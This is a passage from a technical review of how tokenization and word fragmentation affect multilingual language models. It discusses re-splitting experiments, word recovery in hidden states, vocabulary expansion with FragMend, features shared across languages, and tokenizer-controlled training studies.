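Ghosh and Jyothi excluded nine languages from their main analysis because Qwen3 already splits them almost into characters, which leaves few other ways to split them. With Qwen3's vocabulary, an average Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid segmentations, and many Armenian sentences have only one. With Gemma 3's vocabulary, an average Gujarati sentence has about $10^{60}$. Llama doesn't officially support these languages, so Gemma was the only one of the three models that could give a meaningful result.

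They reported separate results for seven of the nine languages. When they split the science questions into characters, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in these seven fell from 47.8% to 43.6%, a relative loss of 9%, and Gemma-3-12B's fell from 53.9% to 40.9%, a relative loss of 24%. Character splitting barely changes the input Qwen3 receives, so its score can't fall far, and any harm from fragmentation is already present in its canonical score. Its smaller loss is therefore not evidence that it handles fragmented Gujarati or Tamil better than Gemma does. Gemma's higher canonical score can't be attributed to its tokenizer alone, because the two models also differ in size and training.

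Re-splitting is therefore least informative for the languages that most need study. A small drop in performance can mean that the model handles fragments well, or that it was trained only on fragments of that language's words.

### How much of the loss is unfamiliarity?

If models lose accuracy mainly because the splits are new to them, training on such splits should remove most of the loss. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested this in English, mostly with questions about the letters in words. Random splits reduced the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8% when it had trained only on canonical tokens. Once fine-tuned on randomly split versions of similar questions, the model kept almost the same accuracy however finely the test questions were split, and it did no worse on canonical input.

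Even a few split examples in the prompt reduced the loss. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.8% on the letter questions with canonical tokens and 72.3% with heavily split ones. When Steger and colleagues also split the ten solved examples in the prompt, the scores were 86.4% and 80.7%, so the gap halved without any change to the model's weights. On a set of easy science questions, the gap shrank from 4.4 points to 1.6. Much of the loss in English therefore seems to come from unfamiliar input rather than an inability to work with small pieces.

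There is less evidence that practice works across languages. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each in 30 versions ranging from canonical tokens to single characters. Average accuracy across languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits, but also from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens. The relative loss from random splits therefore barely changed, going from 8.5% to 8.6%. Training on 30 identical canonical copies of each question gave most of the same improvement. The fine-tuning made the model better at the task but hardly less dependent on its usual tokens, perhaps because it covered few questions and only one language.

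### Recovering words from single characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined what happens between the input and the answer. They gave three models English questions in single characters and looked for the original tokens in the hidden states. At each layer they compared the state at every character with the model's input embeddings and listed the five closest vocabulary entries. They then calculated a recovery score:

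$$R_\ell = \frac{|T \cap P_\ell|}{|T|}$$

$T$ is the set of distinct tokens in the canonical version of the question, and $P_\ell$ is the set of all entries listed at layer $\ell$. A score of 1 means every token in $T$ appeared somewhere in the lists. A token could count even if it appeared in the wrong place, so Yang and colleagues also calculated a score using only tokens that appeared at their own characters. These scores were slightly lower, but the pattern across layers was the same.

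The table shows the highest score at any layer and the loss of accuracy on a set of easy science questions.

| Model | Highest recovery score | Canonical accuracy | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 35.8 points |

A model's highest recovery score doesn't predict its accuracy. Llama recovered more of the original tokens than Qwen but lost far more points. The layer at which recovery happens partly explains the difference. Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovered only about a quarter there and most of the rest in its middle to late layers, where recovery may come too late to be useful. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models recovered more in the early layers and lost less accuracy. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion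 parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion.

Across model families, even early recovery does not reliably predict how many points a model loses. Mistral-7B had a recovery curve similar to Qwen2.5-7B's but lost 58.4 points. Qwen may also represent many words in a form that this method misses, since a useful word representation need not resemble an input embedding. Longer tokens were especially hard to find in Qwen, whose best score fell from 0.86 for two-character tokens to 0.39 for tokens of five or more characters. In Gemma, token length made almost no difference.

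#### Removing the recovered word

To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them from the hidden states. For each original token $t$, they took its vector $w_t$ from the output matrix and subtracted the matching component from the state $h_j$ at each of the token's characters:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j - \langle h_j, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

They did this at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Accuracy fell sharply when they started early but hardly changed when they started late. Since the removal always continued to the last layer, the difference in accuracy between two starting layers shows how much the layers between them depended on the word.

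In Llama, removing the small set of words recovered early did great damage, but starting the removal after the later rise in recovery did almost none. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that timing matters, because words the model recovers late contribute little to the answer. The result fits the idea that fragmentation can leave the model too few layers to use a word. It doesn't prove that Llama would have answered correctly if the missing words had formed sooner.

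The test has two gaps. Yang and colleagues found words with the input embeddings but removed them with the output matrix, and in Qwen2.5-7B these are different sets of vectors. They also don't report removing an unrelated direction for comparison, which would show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the states at all.

#### Attention among a word's characters

To find out how the model combines the characters, Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same original token. Accuracy fell greatly when they blocked it from an early layer onward, but much less when they blocked it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores across the model.

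For example, when the model received "What is the capital of France?" split into single characters, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When the researchers blocked attention only among the characters of "France", the probability fell to 0.18, with Rome at 0.17, Berlin at 0.12 and Madrid at 0.07. The model still predicted capital cities, but it could no longer identify the country in the question.

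Busigin and Pinter also found that early attention carries information between a word's pieces, so models probably use a similar process for characters and for larger fragments. Yang and colleagues saw nearly the same recovery curves when they split words randomly instead of into characters. But all their inputs were English, and the method can find only tokens in the vocabulary, so it can't find most Odia words.

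### Giving the model larger pieces

For languages such as Odia, it makes more sense to join tokens than to split them further. Kaplan and colleagues had already turned whole words that a model could join into new vocabulary entries. Mehta and colleagues extended this to parts of words, such as the "Lay" that a model forms on the way to "Layla". They call such merging subword detokenization. Their method, FragMend, uses it to expand a vocabulary in four steps:

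1. It takes every run of neighbouring tokens within the words of a small text collection as a candidate. A collection of 1,000 text sequences is enough.
2. It applies Patchscopes to the state at the candidate's last token, from each layer in turn. If the model's output starts with the candidate at any layer, the candidate joins the vocabulary.
3. It converts the state from the earliest successful layer into starting embeddings for the new entry.
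4. It trains only the new embeddings on more text in the language and leaves all other weights unchanged.

The third step needs a translation from hidden states to embeddings. For each layer, the researchers fit a matrix $Q_\ell$ on the entries that the vocabulary already has:

$$Q_\ell = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_{v} \lVert Q\,h_\ell(v) - e(v) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell(v)$ is the state that entry $v$ produces at layer $\ell$, and $e(v)$ is its embedding. The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections. The starting embedding of a new piece $s$ is then $Q_\ell h_\ell(s)$. A second matrix gives its starting output embedding in the same way.

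Adding entries to a tokenizer's vocabulary can make its splits worse. Tokenizer software often matches new entries before applying the old merges, so adding "elop" could turn "deve", "lop", "ment" into "de", "v", "elop", "ment". To reduce this problem, Mehta and colleagues discarded pieces shorter than three characters. This raised accuracy on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, from 55.0% to 68.2% in Gujarati and from 49.0% to 62.5% in Odia.

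#### Shorter input, lower accuracy

FragMend added two to three times as many entries as the whole-word method and saved more tokens in every language. Mehta and colleagues also report gains of about 20 points for several languages in non-Latin scripts, based on comparing different starting embeddings for the same new entries. The next table instead compares the expanded model with the original, using Belebele accuracy for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

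| Language | Script | Official support | Original model | Whole words added | FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Latin | Yes | 90.6% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Hungarian | Latin | Yes | 93.9% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| Serbian | Cyrillic | Yes | 90.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | Yes | 80.9% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | Yes | 79.6% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Burmese | Burmese | Yes | 76.0% | 72.8% | 61.6% |
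| Odia | Odia | Yes | 81.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | No | 53.7% | 48.6% | 47.6% |
| Māori | Latin | No | 43.7% | 39.0% | 34.6% |

Accuracy fell in every language, most sharply in Odia and Burmese, which had the highest token ratios in the original model. On a simpler test, identifying the topic of a sentence, the losses were smaller and Gujarati improved slightly, from 82.8 to 83.9. FragMend therefore mainly shortens the input, with some loss of accuracy. The expanded models also used the new entries sparingly when generating text, achieving less than half of the possible reduction in tokens in most languages.

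The starting embeddings matter most in non-Latin scripts, where embeddings built from the model's own states usually beat simply averaging the embeddings of the old pieces. Averaging worked best in Latin-script languages, possibly because a Latin-script fragment often carries some meaning. A fragment of an Odia character carries almost none, so averaging it with other fragments gives a poor starting point. In translation from English, however, embeddings built from the model's states lost their advantage. The two methods scored almost equally in Gujarati, and averaging did slightly better in Odia. Mehta and colleagues consider such translation scores unreliable for these languages.

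The method worked poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic, Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model's states for these languages are weaker because it had little training on them. If so, a new vocabulary entry can only preserve a representation that the model has already learned, and the shortage of training data would still limit performance in these languages even if words were split better.

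The model did worse when words arrived whole, but this does not rule out the idea that joining tokens uses up valuable layers. Whole words should free those layers for other work, but the layers had been trained to process fragments. Mehta and colleagues left them unchanged, so the model could not learn to use them differently. The Engram model of Cheng and colleagues, which trained with its lookup table from the start, did improve. The new embeddings in Mehta and colleagues' experiment are also only approximations, and their errors could outweigh any benefit from the extra depth.

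FragMend records the first layer at which each piece becomes readable. Comparing these layers across languages could show whether words form later in Odia than in English, but Mehta and colleagues use them only to build embeddings.

In four low-resource languages with non-Latin scripts, the method's token savings rose with model size from the 0.8-billion-parameter to the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, apart from a dip at 4 billion. Mehta and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller models have fewer parameters for their many languages to share and fewer layers in which to combine the pieces of a word. Separating these two explanations would require models with equal parameter counts but different numbers of layers.

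## Where features shared between languages appear when words are fragmented

After a model combines the pieces of a fragmented word, it can share the word's meaning across languages only if the word activates the same features as its translations. Harrasse and colleagues studied this in small multilingual models. They recorded which features respond to which languages at each layer and traced how the models processed fragmented Arabic words. They conclude that Arabic reaches the same shared stage as the other languages, but with a weaker signal.

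### Five languages and one tokenizer

Harrasse and colleagues' main models follow the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The training text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of it, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. All the models use the same BPE tokenizer, which has 119,547 entries and which the team trained on equal amounts of the five languages. Differences between these models therefore come from the language mix, not the tokenizer.

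Equal training text did not lead to equally good splits:

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility (tokens per word) | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between token and morpheme boundaries (coherence) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Tokens that carry no meaning | 89% | 58% |

The tokenizer splits "reading" into "read" and "ing", but it splits the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", which joins the article to the first letter of the noun. The number of tokens is a smaller problem than their content. Arabic takes only 29% more tokens per word than English here, while Qwen3 needs almost ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, according to Mehta and colleagues. The two measures differ, but the Arabic gap is clearly mild.

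Harrasse and colleagues give two different causes for the splitting. In the abstract, they attribute it to a tokenizer bias toward English. In an appendix, they report fertility ratios from 0.96 for French to 1.06 for Arabic, and conclude that the vocabulary is allocated fairly and that the structure of Arabic words causes the splitting. The second explanation is more convincing, since Arabic attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns to its words. But they tried only one tokenizer, so they could not test either explanation.

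### Scoring how widely a feature is shared

The researchers found features by training cross-layer transcoders, which break the output of each MLP into features. They used equal numbers of internal states from each language because the transcoders would otherwise have learned more features for the most common language.

They then ran 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens, balanced across the languages, and counted a feature as active in a sequence if it responded to at least one token. If a feature is active in $A_l$ sequences of language $l$, its multilingual score is the entropy of its distribution over languages, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

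$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

The table shows the score for four imaginary features, each active in 100 sequences.

| English | German | French | Chinese | Arabic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.00 |

For the third feature, each of four languages has $p_l = 0.25$, so the entropy is $\log 4$ and the score is $\log 4 / \log 5 = 0.86$. The score separates shared features from features specific to one language, but it falls only slightly when a feature is missing from one of the five languages.

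Harrasse and colleagues calculated one score per layer by averaging the scores of its features, giving more weight to features that are active more often. They also calculated this average using only the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly. The resulting values were lower but followed the same trend across layers.

### The same peak for every language mix

The average score was low in the first layers, where many features respond to a single token. It rose sharply in the middle, peaked around layers 5 and 6, and fell toward the output. This pattern appeared at every English share from 20% to 90% and in the model trained without English, so a shared stage doesn't depend on English dominating the training text.

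The researchers also drew attribution graphs for Arabic, which show, for a single prompt, which active features strengthened which others and how they contributed to the prediction. In two prompts, one about drinking tea and one listing the four seasons, the Arabic graphs showed features up to layer 3 rebuilding words from fragments. When the tokenizer left words whole, features in layer 0 sometimes already linked them to their translations. Despite the delay in Arabic, the middle layers of its graphs contained multilingual groups of features like those in the other languages.

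In Arabic, joining tokens into words thus seems to take up the first third of the model. A delay should be easier to find in these models because they use learned absolute positions, and Busigin and Pinter found that such models need more layers to join tokens than models with rotary positions.

But the peak at layers 5 and 6 can't show whether Arabic starts sharing features later than the other languages, because the score pools all five. If Arabic started at layer 7 instead of layer 5, the scores at layers 5 and 6 would be lower, but they would also be lower if another language started late or if all five shared fewer features. A separate curve for Arabic and English would show whether Arabic started late, but the researchers plotted only the pooled score.

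Counting in tokens also puts Arabic at a disadvantage. A 16-token sequence holds about eight Arabic words but more than ten English ones, so a concept's feature has fewer chances to activate in Arabic. If the training data has equal numbers of Arabic and English tokens, it contains about a fifth fewer Arabic words than English words, though each Arabic word often contains more morphemes.

Harrasse and colleagues report one measure for individual language pairs, but it is hard to interpret. At the 90% English share, 86.6% of the features specific to either Chinese or Arabic were also specific to the other, compared with 78.1% for French and German. They define a feature as language-specific if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the definition as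 stated can't produce overlaps this high.

### Weak links from fragments

The evidence for a weaker signal comes from the model trained on equal shares of the five languages. For two tasks, the researchers identified the group of features that the model needs for the right answer. They then measured how strongly each language's tokens point toward that group:

$$\text{edge strength} = e \cdot g$$

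Here $e$ is the state just after the embedding table and $g$ is the direction the group responds to. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the links (correlation −0.82). Harrasse and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a split word's meaning is spread over several fragments instead of concentrated in one embedding.

However, they measured the link before any layer had joined the fragments. The embedding of "ad" can't point toward a concept that depends on the whole word for "radar", so we should expect a weak link even if the model later joins the fragments perfectly. To show lasting damage, they would have to measure the link again at the word's last token, after the early layers. The correlation is also uncertain because it covers only five languages. If each counts as one observation, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

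Their measurements of the features themselves are more relevant. The groups needed for the answer were consistently more active in English than in the other languages. Given the Arabic version of "Football, cycling, baseball are all", the equally trained model failed to produce "sports", though it succeeded in the other four languages. The researchers then added the features of the "say sports" group to the residual stream:

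$$v_{\text{int}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i)$$

Here $v(f_i)$ is the vector that feature $f_i$ writes into the model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model gave the right answer. They had similar success with a prompt asking for the opposite of "men", where they also suppressed a competing group of features that made the model repeat "men".

These experiments show that the later layers can turn the right features into the right Arabic word, but not why the features were weak. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 and kept those that worked, and a strong enough push toward "sports" could correct the answer whether the original signal was weak, late or missing.

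Training data also explains part of the weakness. In the model trained on 90% English text, the Arabic graph for the "men" prompt lacked the group linking men and women. The group appeared in the model trained on 50% English text, where the Arabic share was 12.5% instead of 2.5%. Both models used the same tokenizer, so it can't account for that change. But Arabic still did worse than English when both had equal shares, so splitting, word structure or script may also have an effect.

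When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Arabic, German or Chinese, its features changed most in the late layers. They argue that the features that change indicate what was difficult for the model. By that reasoning, producing Arabic was a bigger problem than joining its tokens. The early layers did get better at joining tokens in Arabic and German, but worse in Chinese.

The study is better evidence for weakening than for delay. It doesn't establish that fragmentation causes the weakening, because Arabic differs from English in script and word structure as well as in tokens. The researchers grouped the features by hand, although they checked the groups by intervening on them. They traced only a few dozen prompts, mostly in models far smaller than those in use today.

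### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied sharing in a much larger model and measured it separately for each pair of languages. In their prompts asking for the opposite of "small", they counted 27 features in the multilingual groups. Twenty were active in English, French and Chinese, but only ten influenced the answer enough to remain in the simplified graphs for all three. A feature can therefore be active in several languages without influencing the answer equally in each.

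In the French prompt, Claude's tokenizer splits "contraire" ("opposite") into several tokens, and the graph shows the model joining them and then activating multilingual features. This is one common word in a language with plenty of training text, so it shows only that a split word can still activate features shared between languages.

The researchers also tested paragraphs on many topics, along with their French and Chinese translations. At each layer, they recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph, then divided the number active in both versions by the number active in either. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic says the proportion of shared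 features in Haiku is more than twice that in the smaller model.

This measure works regardless of which token holds a concept, but fragmentation can still lower the score without reducing the number of shared concepts. Suppose that 40 features are active in both versions of a paragraph and 20 more are active in each version alone. The overlap is $40/80 = 0.50$. If heavier splitting activates another 20 features that respond only to fragments, the overlap falls to $40/100 = 0.40$. In the early layers, where many features respond to single tokens, this could make the shared stage appear to start later than it does. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many tokens each translation took, so the size of the effect in their data is unknown.

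### Reading one token or averaging them all

Other studies compare internal states directly instead of counting features. Their results depend on which token's state they use. Using the state at a token before the word's last one makes the word's concept seem to form late or not at all. This is easy to overlook in English, where a common word is usually a single token.

Many researchers avoid choosing a token by averaging over all of them, but that creates another problem. Imagine a word of $k$ tokens whose last state is the concept $c$ and whose other states $f_1, \dots, f_{k-1}$ contain only information about fragments. If all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the similarity between their average and the concept is

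$$\cos\left(\frac{c + f_1 + \dots + f_{k-1}}{k},\ c\right) = \frac{1/k}{1/\sqrt{k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The result is 1 for a single token, 0.71 for two tokens, 0.50 for four and 0.33 for nine, even though the concept is equally strong at the last token in each case. Real states are not at right angles, so the actual loss would usually be smaller. Averaging can also make the shared stage seem to start later than it does. If researchers date that stage by the first layer where similarity passes a fixed threshold, a curve that is lower throughout will pass it at a later layer.

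In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the difference between Qwen3-32B's average state when it answers as an assistant and when it plays a character, for each of 31 languages. In some languages, this difference was smaller and less similar to its English counterpart. They asked whether splitting words into fragments could explain this.

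The size of the difference and its similarity to English both declined as the number of tokens per character rose, with correlations of −0.755 and −0.875. The researchers then added each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, as a second predictor. Tokens per character no longer helped to predict the size ($p = 0.544$), but for similarity to English it remained almost as important as the share of web pages, with standardised coefficients of −0.429 and 0.485.

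So the amount of text in a language doesn't explain away the link between splitting and similarity. The cause could still be the averaging, a real loss of shared meaning, or script, which this regression left out. A style of answering is also a different kind of representation from the concept behind a word.

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) examines word meaning more directly, comparing multilingual and monolingual models on ambiguous words. It reports that the multilingual models split these words into more tokens, and that words split into several tokens had poorer representations. Whether a model was multilingual no longer mattered once the analysis included token count, attention to the words that resolve the ambiguity, and how evenly the representations used the available space. This fits the idea that splitting words weakens their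 representations, but the models also differed in their training data, so token count need not be the cause.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one script to the other without changing the words. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran Gemma-3-27B on 300 Serbian sentences in both scripts, and on English and Russian versions for comparison. The tokenizer produced 1.98 tokens per word for Serbian in Latin script, 2.26 for Serbian in Cyrillic, and 1.24 for English.

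Karne used a sparse autoencoder to find the features active at each sentence's last token. Averaged over the layers, the two Serbian versions shared 73% of their combined features. Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic, shared 50%. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation shared 39%, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

The Cyrillic version took 5.4 more tokens per sentence on average. Sentences with a larger difference in token count had slightly less overlap between scripts, but the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Karne concludes that tokenization does not meaningfully drive the difference between scripts. That is fair for a 14% gap in tokens per word, but the result is weak evidence about languages that need several times as many tokens as English. Reading only the last token could also hide a delay in individual words,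 as long as the model combined each word's tokens early enough to pass its meaning on to the last token.

The choice of token mattered in this study too. Only measuring at the last token clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Averaging over all tokens ranked the comparisons in the same order, but the values varied erratically from layer to layer. Taking each feature's highest value in the sentence pushed the overlap close to 100% for every comparison.

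Karne also selected features that were active for the same content in English and Russian and had labels describing that content. The table shows how often these features were inactive for the Serbian version.

| Layer (of 62) | Latin script | Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between the scripts grew with depth. If extra tokens only delayed these concepts, the gap should have been widest in the early layers and then closed. Karne suggests that deeper layers may favour the forms that were most common in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably rarer online than Serbian Latin. There could still be a short delay, because the measurements start at layer 16, by which time a model has probably joined words of two or three tokens.

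According to Karne, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found a much larger effect of script. Languages normally written in other scripts activated largely different features when converted to Latin letters. Such converted text is rare in training data, whereas both written forms of Serbian are in everyday use, so unfamiliarity may explain much of the difference between the two results.

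### When the lens needs a single token

The logit lens can mislead in another way, because it shows only the next token. For their main test, Wendler and colleagues used 139 Chinese words that Llama-2's tokenizer keeps whole. They also translated these words into other languages, where many were split:

| Language | Words tested | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 (100%) |
| French | 56 | 31 (55%) |
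| German | 104 | 45 (43%) |
| Russian | 115 | 15 (13%) |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 (1%) |

The researchers left out German, French and Russian words that began with the same token as their English translations, because the lens could not have distinguished the two languages for those words.

The score for a split word was the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that could begin it. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as the whole word. This makes it possible to measure split words, but "f" could also begin "fish" or "fire". A high score therefore means that the model gives a high probability to a suitable first piece, which is weaker evidence that it has the right concept.

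The English version of the answer still appeared before the target-language version in almost every test, including tests where most words were split into several tokens. Choosing single-token Chinese words therefore didn't cause the detour through English, though tokenization may affect how strong it looks. When the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word became readable at the same time as the English one, while in French, German and Russian the English word came first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is weaker when a language has its own whole-word tokens. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation, because only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the repetition task Estonian behaved more like Chinese than the other languages did.

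The lens also gives little evidence here of when the model joined the pieces of words in the prompt, because all the readings come from the prompt's last token, normally the quotation mark that opens the answer. In a translation from French, they show when the English word becomes readable at that quotation mark, so its rise around the middle layers doesn't measure how long detokenization of the French word takes.

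*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) extends the lens from the next token to whole answers. This avoids judging a word by its first piece, but it can make long answers seem to emerge at later layers than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.8 at some layer, a one-token answer scores 0.8, but a four-token answer scores only 0.41 because its token probabilities are multiplied. Unless researchers correct for length, the longer answer will pass a threshold of 0.5 at a later layer, even if the token probabilities in both answers are the same at every layer.

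Newer lenses are first fitted on text to learn how intermediate states relate to the model's final output, and the same state can look English or Chinese depending on the language of that text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compares a version fitted on English text with one fitted on Chinese text for the model Ministral-3-8B. Depending on the layer, the two versions ranked different tokens first for 64 to 100% of prompts. Refitting on other text in the same language changed the top token for only 1 to 10% of prompts.

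## Training the same model with better and worse tokenizers

Harrasse and colleagues changed the mix of languages in the training text but kept one tokenizer, so they couldn't measure the tokenizer's effect. von Rad and colleagues changed only the tokenizer. With better tokenizers, the models' representations of translations became similar in earlier layers, and each model's two languages shared more of the neurons it uses to recall facts. But English training text didn't help the other languages any more than it did with worse tokenizers.

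### One vocabulary size, four ways to fill it

The experiment covers English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Of the 39 models, 16 trained on equal shares of English and one other language, and 23 trained on a single language as baselines. Each model has 16 layers, about 1.1 billion parameters and rotary position embeddings. The bilingual models trained on 30 billion tokens of web text, which had passed the same quality filter in every language.

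Each tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 65,000 entries, learned from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. If the entries were split equally among the languages and none were shared, each language would get about 160 with 419 languages, 3,300 with 20, 13,000 with five and 33,000 with two. The real differences are smaller because languages with the same alphabet share many tokens. The researchers call the 419-language tokenizer "starved" and the five-language one "fair". They made a separate two-language tokenizer for each language pair.

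The starved tokenizer copies the design of the one that *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used to measure transfer between 38 languages, so it is not an artificial worst case. Von Rad and colleagues later obtained the original and found that the two vocabularies overlapped by 71%. The two tokenizers differed by only one to three tokens per sentence in English, German, French and Arabic, and they split the Chinese test sentences identically.

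For the same number of training tokens, models with the fair tokenizer saw 20 to 48% more text, depending on the language. Any benefit could therefore come from the extra text as well as from the longer tokens.

### Finding a translation at each layer

The researchers measured cross-lingual alignment with a retrieval test from *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024). The test takes a set of sentences in two languages and checks whether each sentence's vector is closer to its translation's vector than to any other sentence's.

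Each sentence first needs a single vector. Later tokens have more context, so the test gives them more weight:

$$e_\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, h_{\ell,t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{t}{1 + 2 + \dots + T}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. In a sentence of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, so that $S_{ii}$ compares a sentence with its own translation. The MEXA score at layer $\ell$ is

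$$\mu(\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(S_{ii}(\ell) > \max_{j \ne i}\{S_{ij}(\ell),\, S_{ji}(\ell)\}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An imaginary example with three sentence pairs shows how this works:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German 1 | **0.82** | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| German 2 | 0.78 | **0.79** | 0.76 |
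| German 3 | 0.70 | 0.74 | **0.77** |

Pairs 1 and 3 pass because their similarities, 0.82 and 0.77, are each the highest in their row and column. Pair 2 fails because English 2 is closer to German 1 (0.80) than to its own translation (0.79). The score is therefore 2/3, although all the similarities are high.

Raw similarity can be high even for unrelated sentences, a problem that ranking the sentences avoids. In one model that Kargaran and colleagues tested, the average similarity between English sentences and their translations correlated across languages at 0.92 with the average for unrelated sentences. A high MEXA score is also unlikely to arise by chance, since random vectors would score about 0.005 with 100 sentence pairs.

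#### Alignment moves to earlier layers

Tokenizers that covered fewer languages produced much higher alignment, mainly in layers 0 to 8. In layers 9 to 15, alignment was high with every tokenizer until it dropped at the last layer. The fair tokenizer's advantage appeared after 2 to 5 billion training tokens and lasted until the end of training.

For English and German, the researchers report the first layer at which the MEXA score reaches 0.90:

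| Languages in the tokenizer | First layer with MEXA of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 419 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 |

The model thus reaches the same level of alignment three layers earlier, almost a fifth of its depth. Limisiewicz and colleagues had earlier found no effect of vocabulary allocation on sentence retrieval, but they examined only the output layer, where this difference does not appear.

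Giving a language more vocabulary didn't always improve alignment. French alignment in layers 0 to 8 barely changed between the 20-language and five-language tokenizers. Chinese alignment improved as the number of languages dropped to five, then fell with the tokenizer made only for English and Chinese. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most Chinese text, so additional entries go to multi-character tokens that add little. This is plausible because their tokenizer settings reserve an entry for nearly every character in the tokenizer's training text. Even with a crowded vocabulary, Chinese text therefore mostly splits into meaningful characters, unlike the meaningless fragments a German word may split into. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it accounts better for a lack of improvement than for a decline.

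#### Facts become readable earlier

The researchers also applied the logit lens to factual questions. When they asked the bilingual models for the capital of France in each of the four partner languages, the early layers gave unrelated tokens such as "Human". In all four languages, the correct answer appeared at an earlier layer with the fair tokenizer than with the starved one.

A larger test used a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages, which von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) introduced in *PolyFact*. The lens accuracy at each layer measures how often the model already favours the right answer, with 25% expected by chance. This accuracy also rose at earlier layers with the fair tokenizer. A related measure was the first layer at which the lens's top token matched the model's final output. With the fair tokenizer, this match generally came about 0.2 to 2 layers earlier, and the shift was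 especially clear in Arabic translation.

### Neurons that two languages share

Similar vectors don't prove that a model uses the same stored knowledge for both languages. To test whether it does, von Rad and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons that a model uses to recall individual facts. They chose facts that the model knew in both of its languages and whose answers were spelled differently in each, which excludes answers such as "Paris" in English and French. For each fact and language, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer, then selected the 100 neurons with the highest values.

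They then switched those neurons off and measured how far the log-likelihood of the correct answer fell. For a question in German, switching off the neurons found with the German question gives a drop of $d_{\text{own}}$, and switching off those found with the English question gives $d_{\text{cross}}$. If both languages rely on the same neurons, the two drops should be similar.

Many of these neurons help the model recall any fact, so switching off the neurons for a different fact also does great damage. The researchers measured this as well ($b_{\text{own}}$ and $b_{\text{cross}}$) and subtracted it. The result is the causal transfer rate (CTR):

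$$\text{CTR} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

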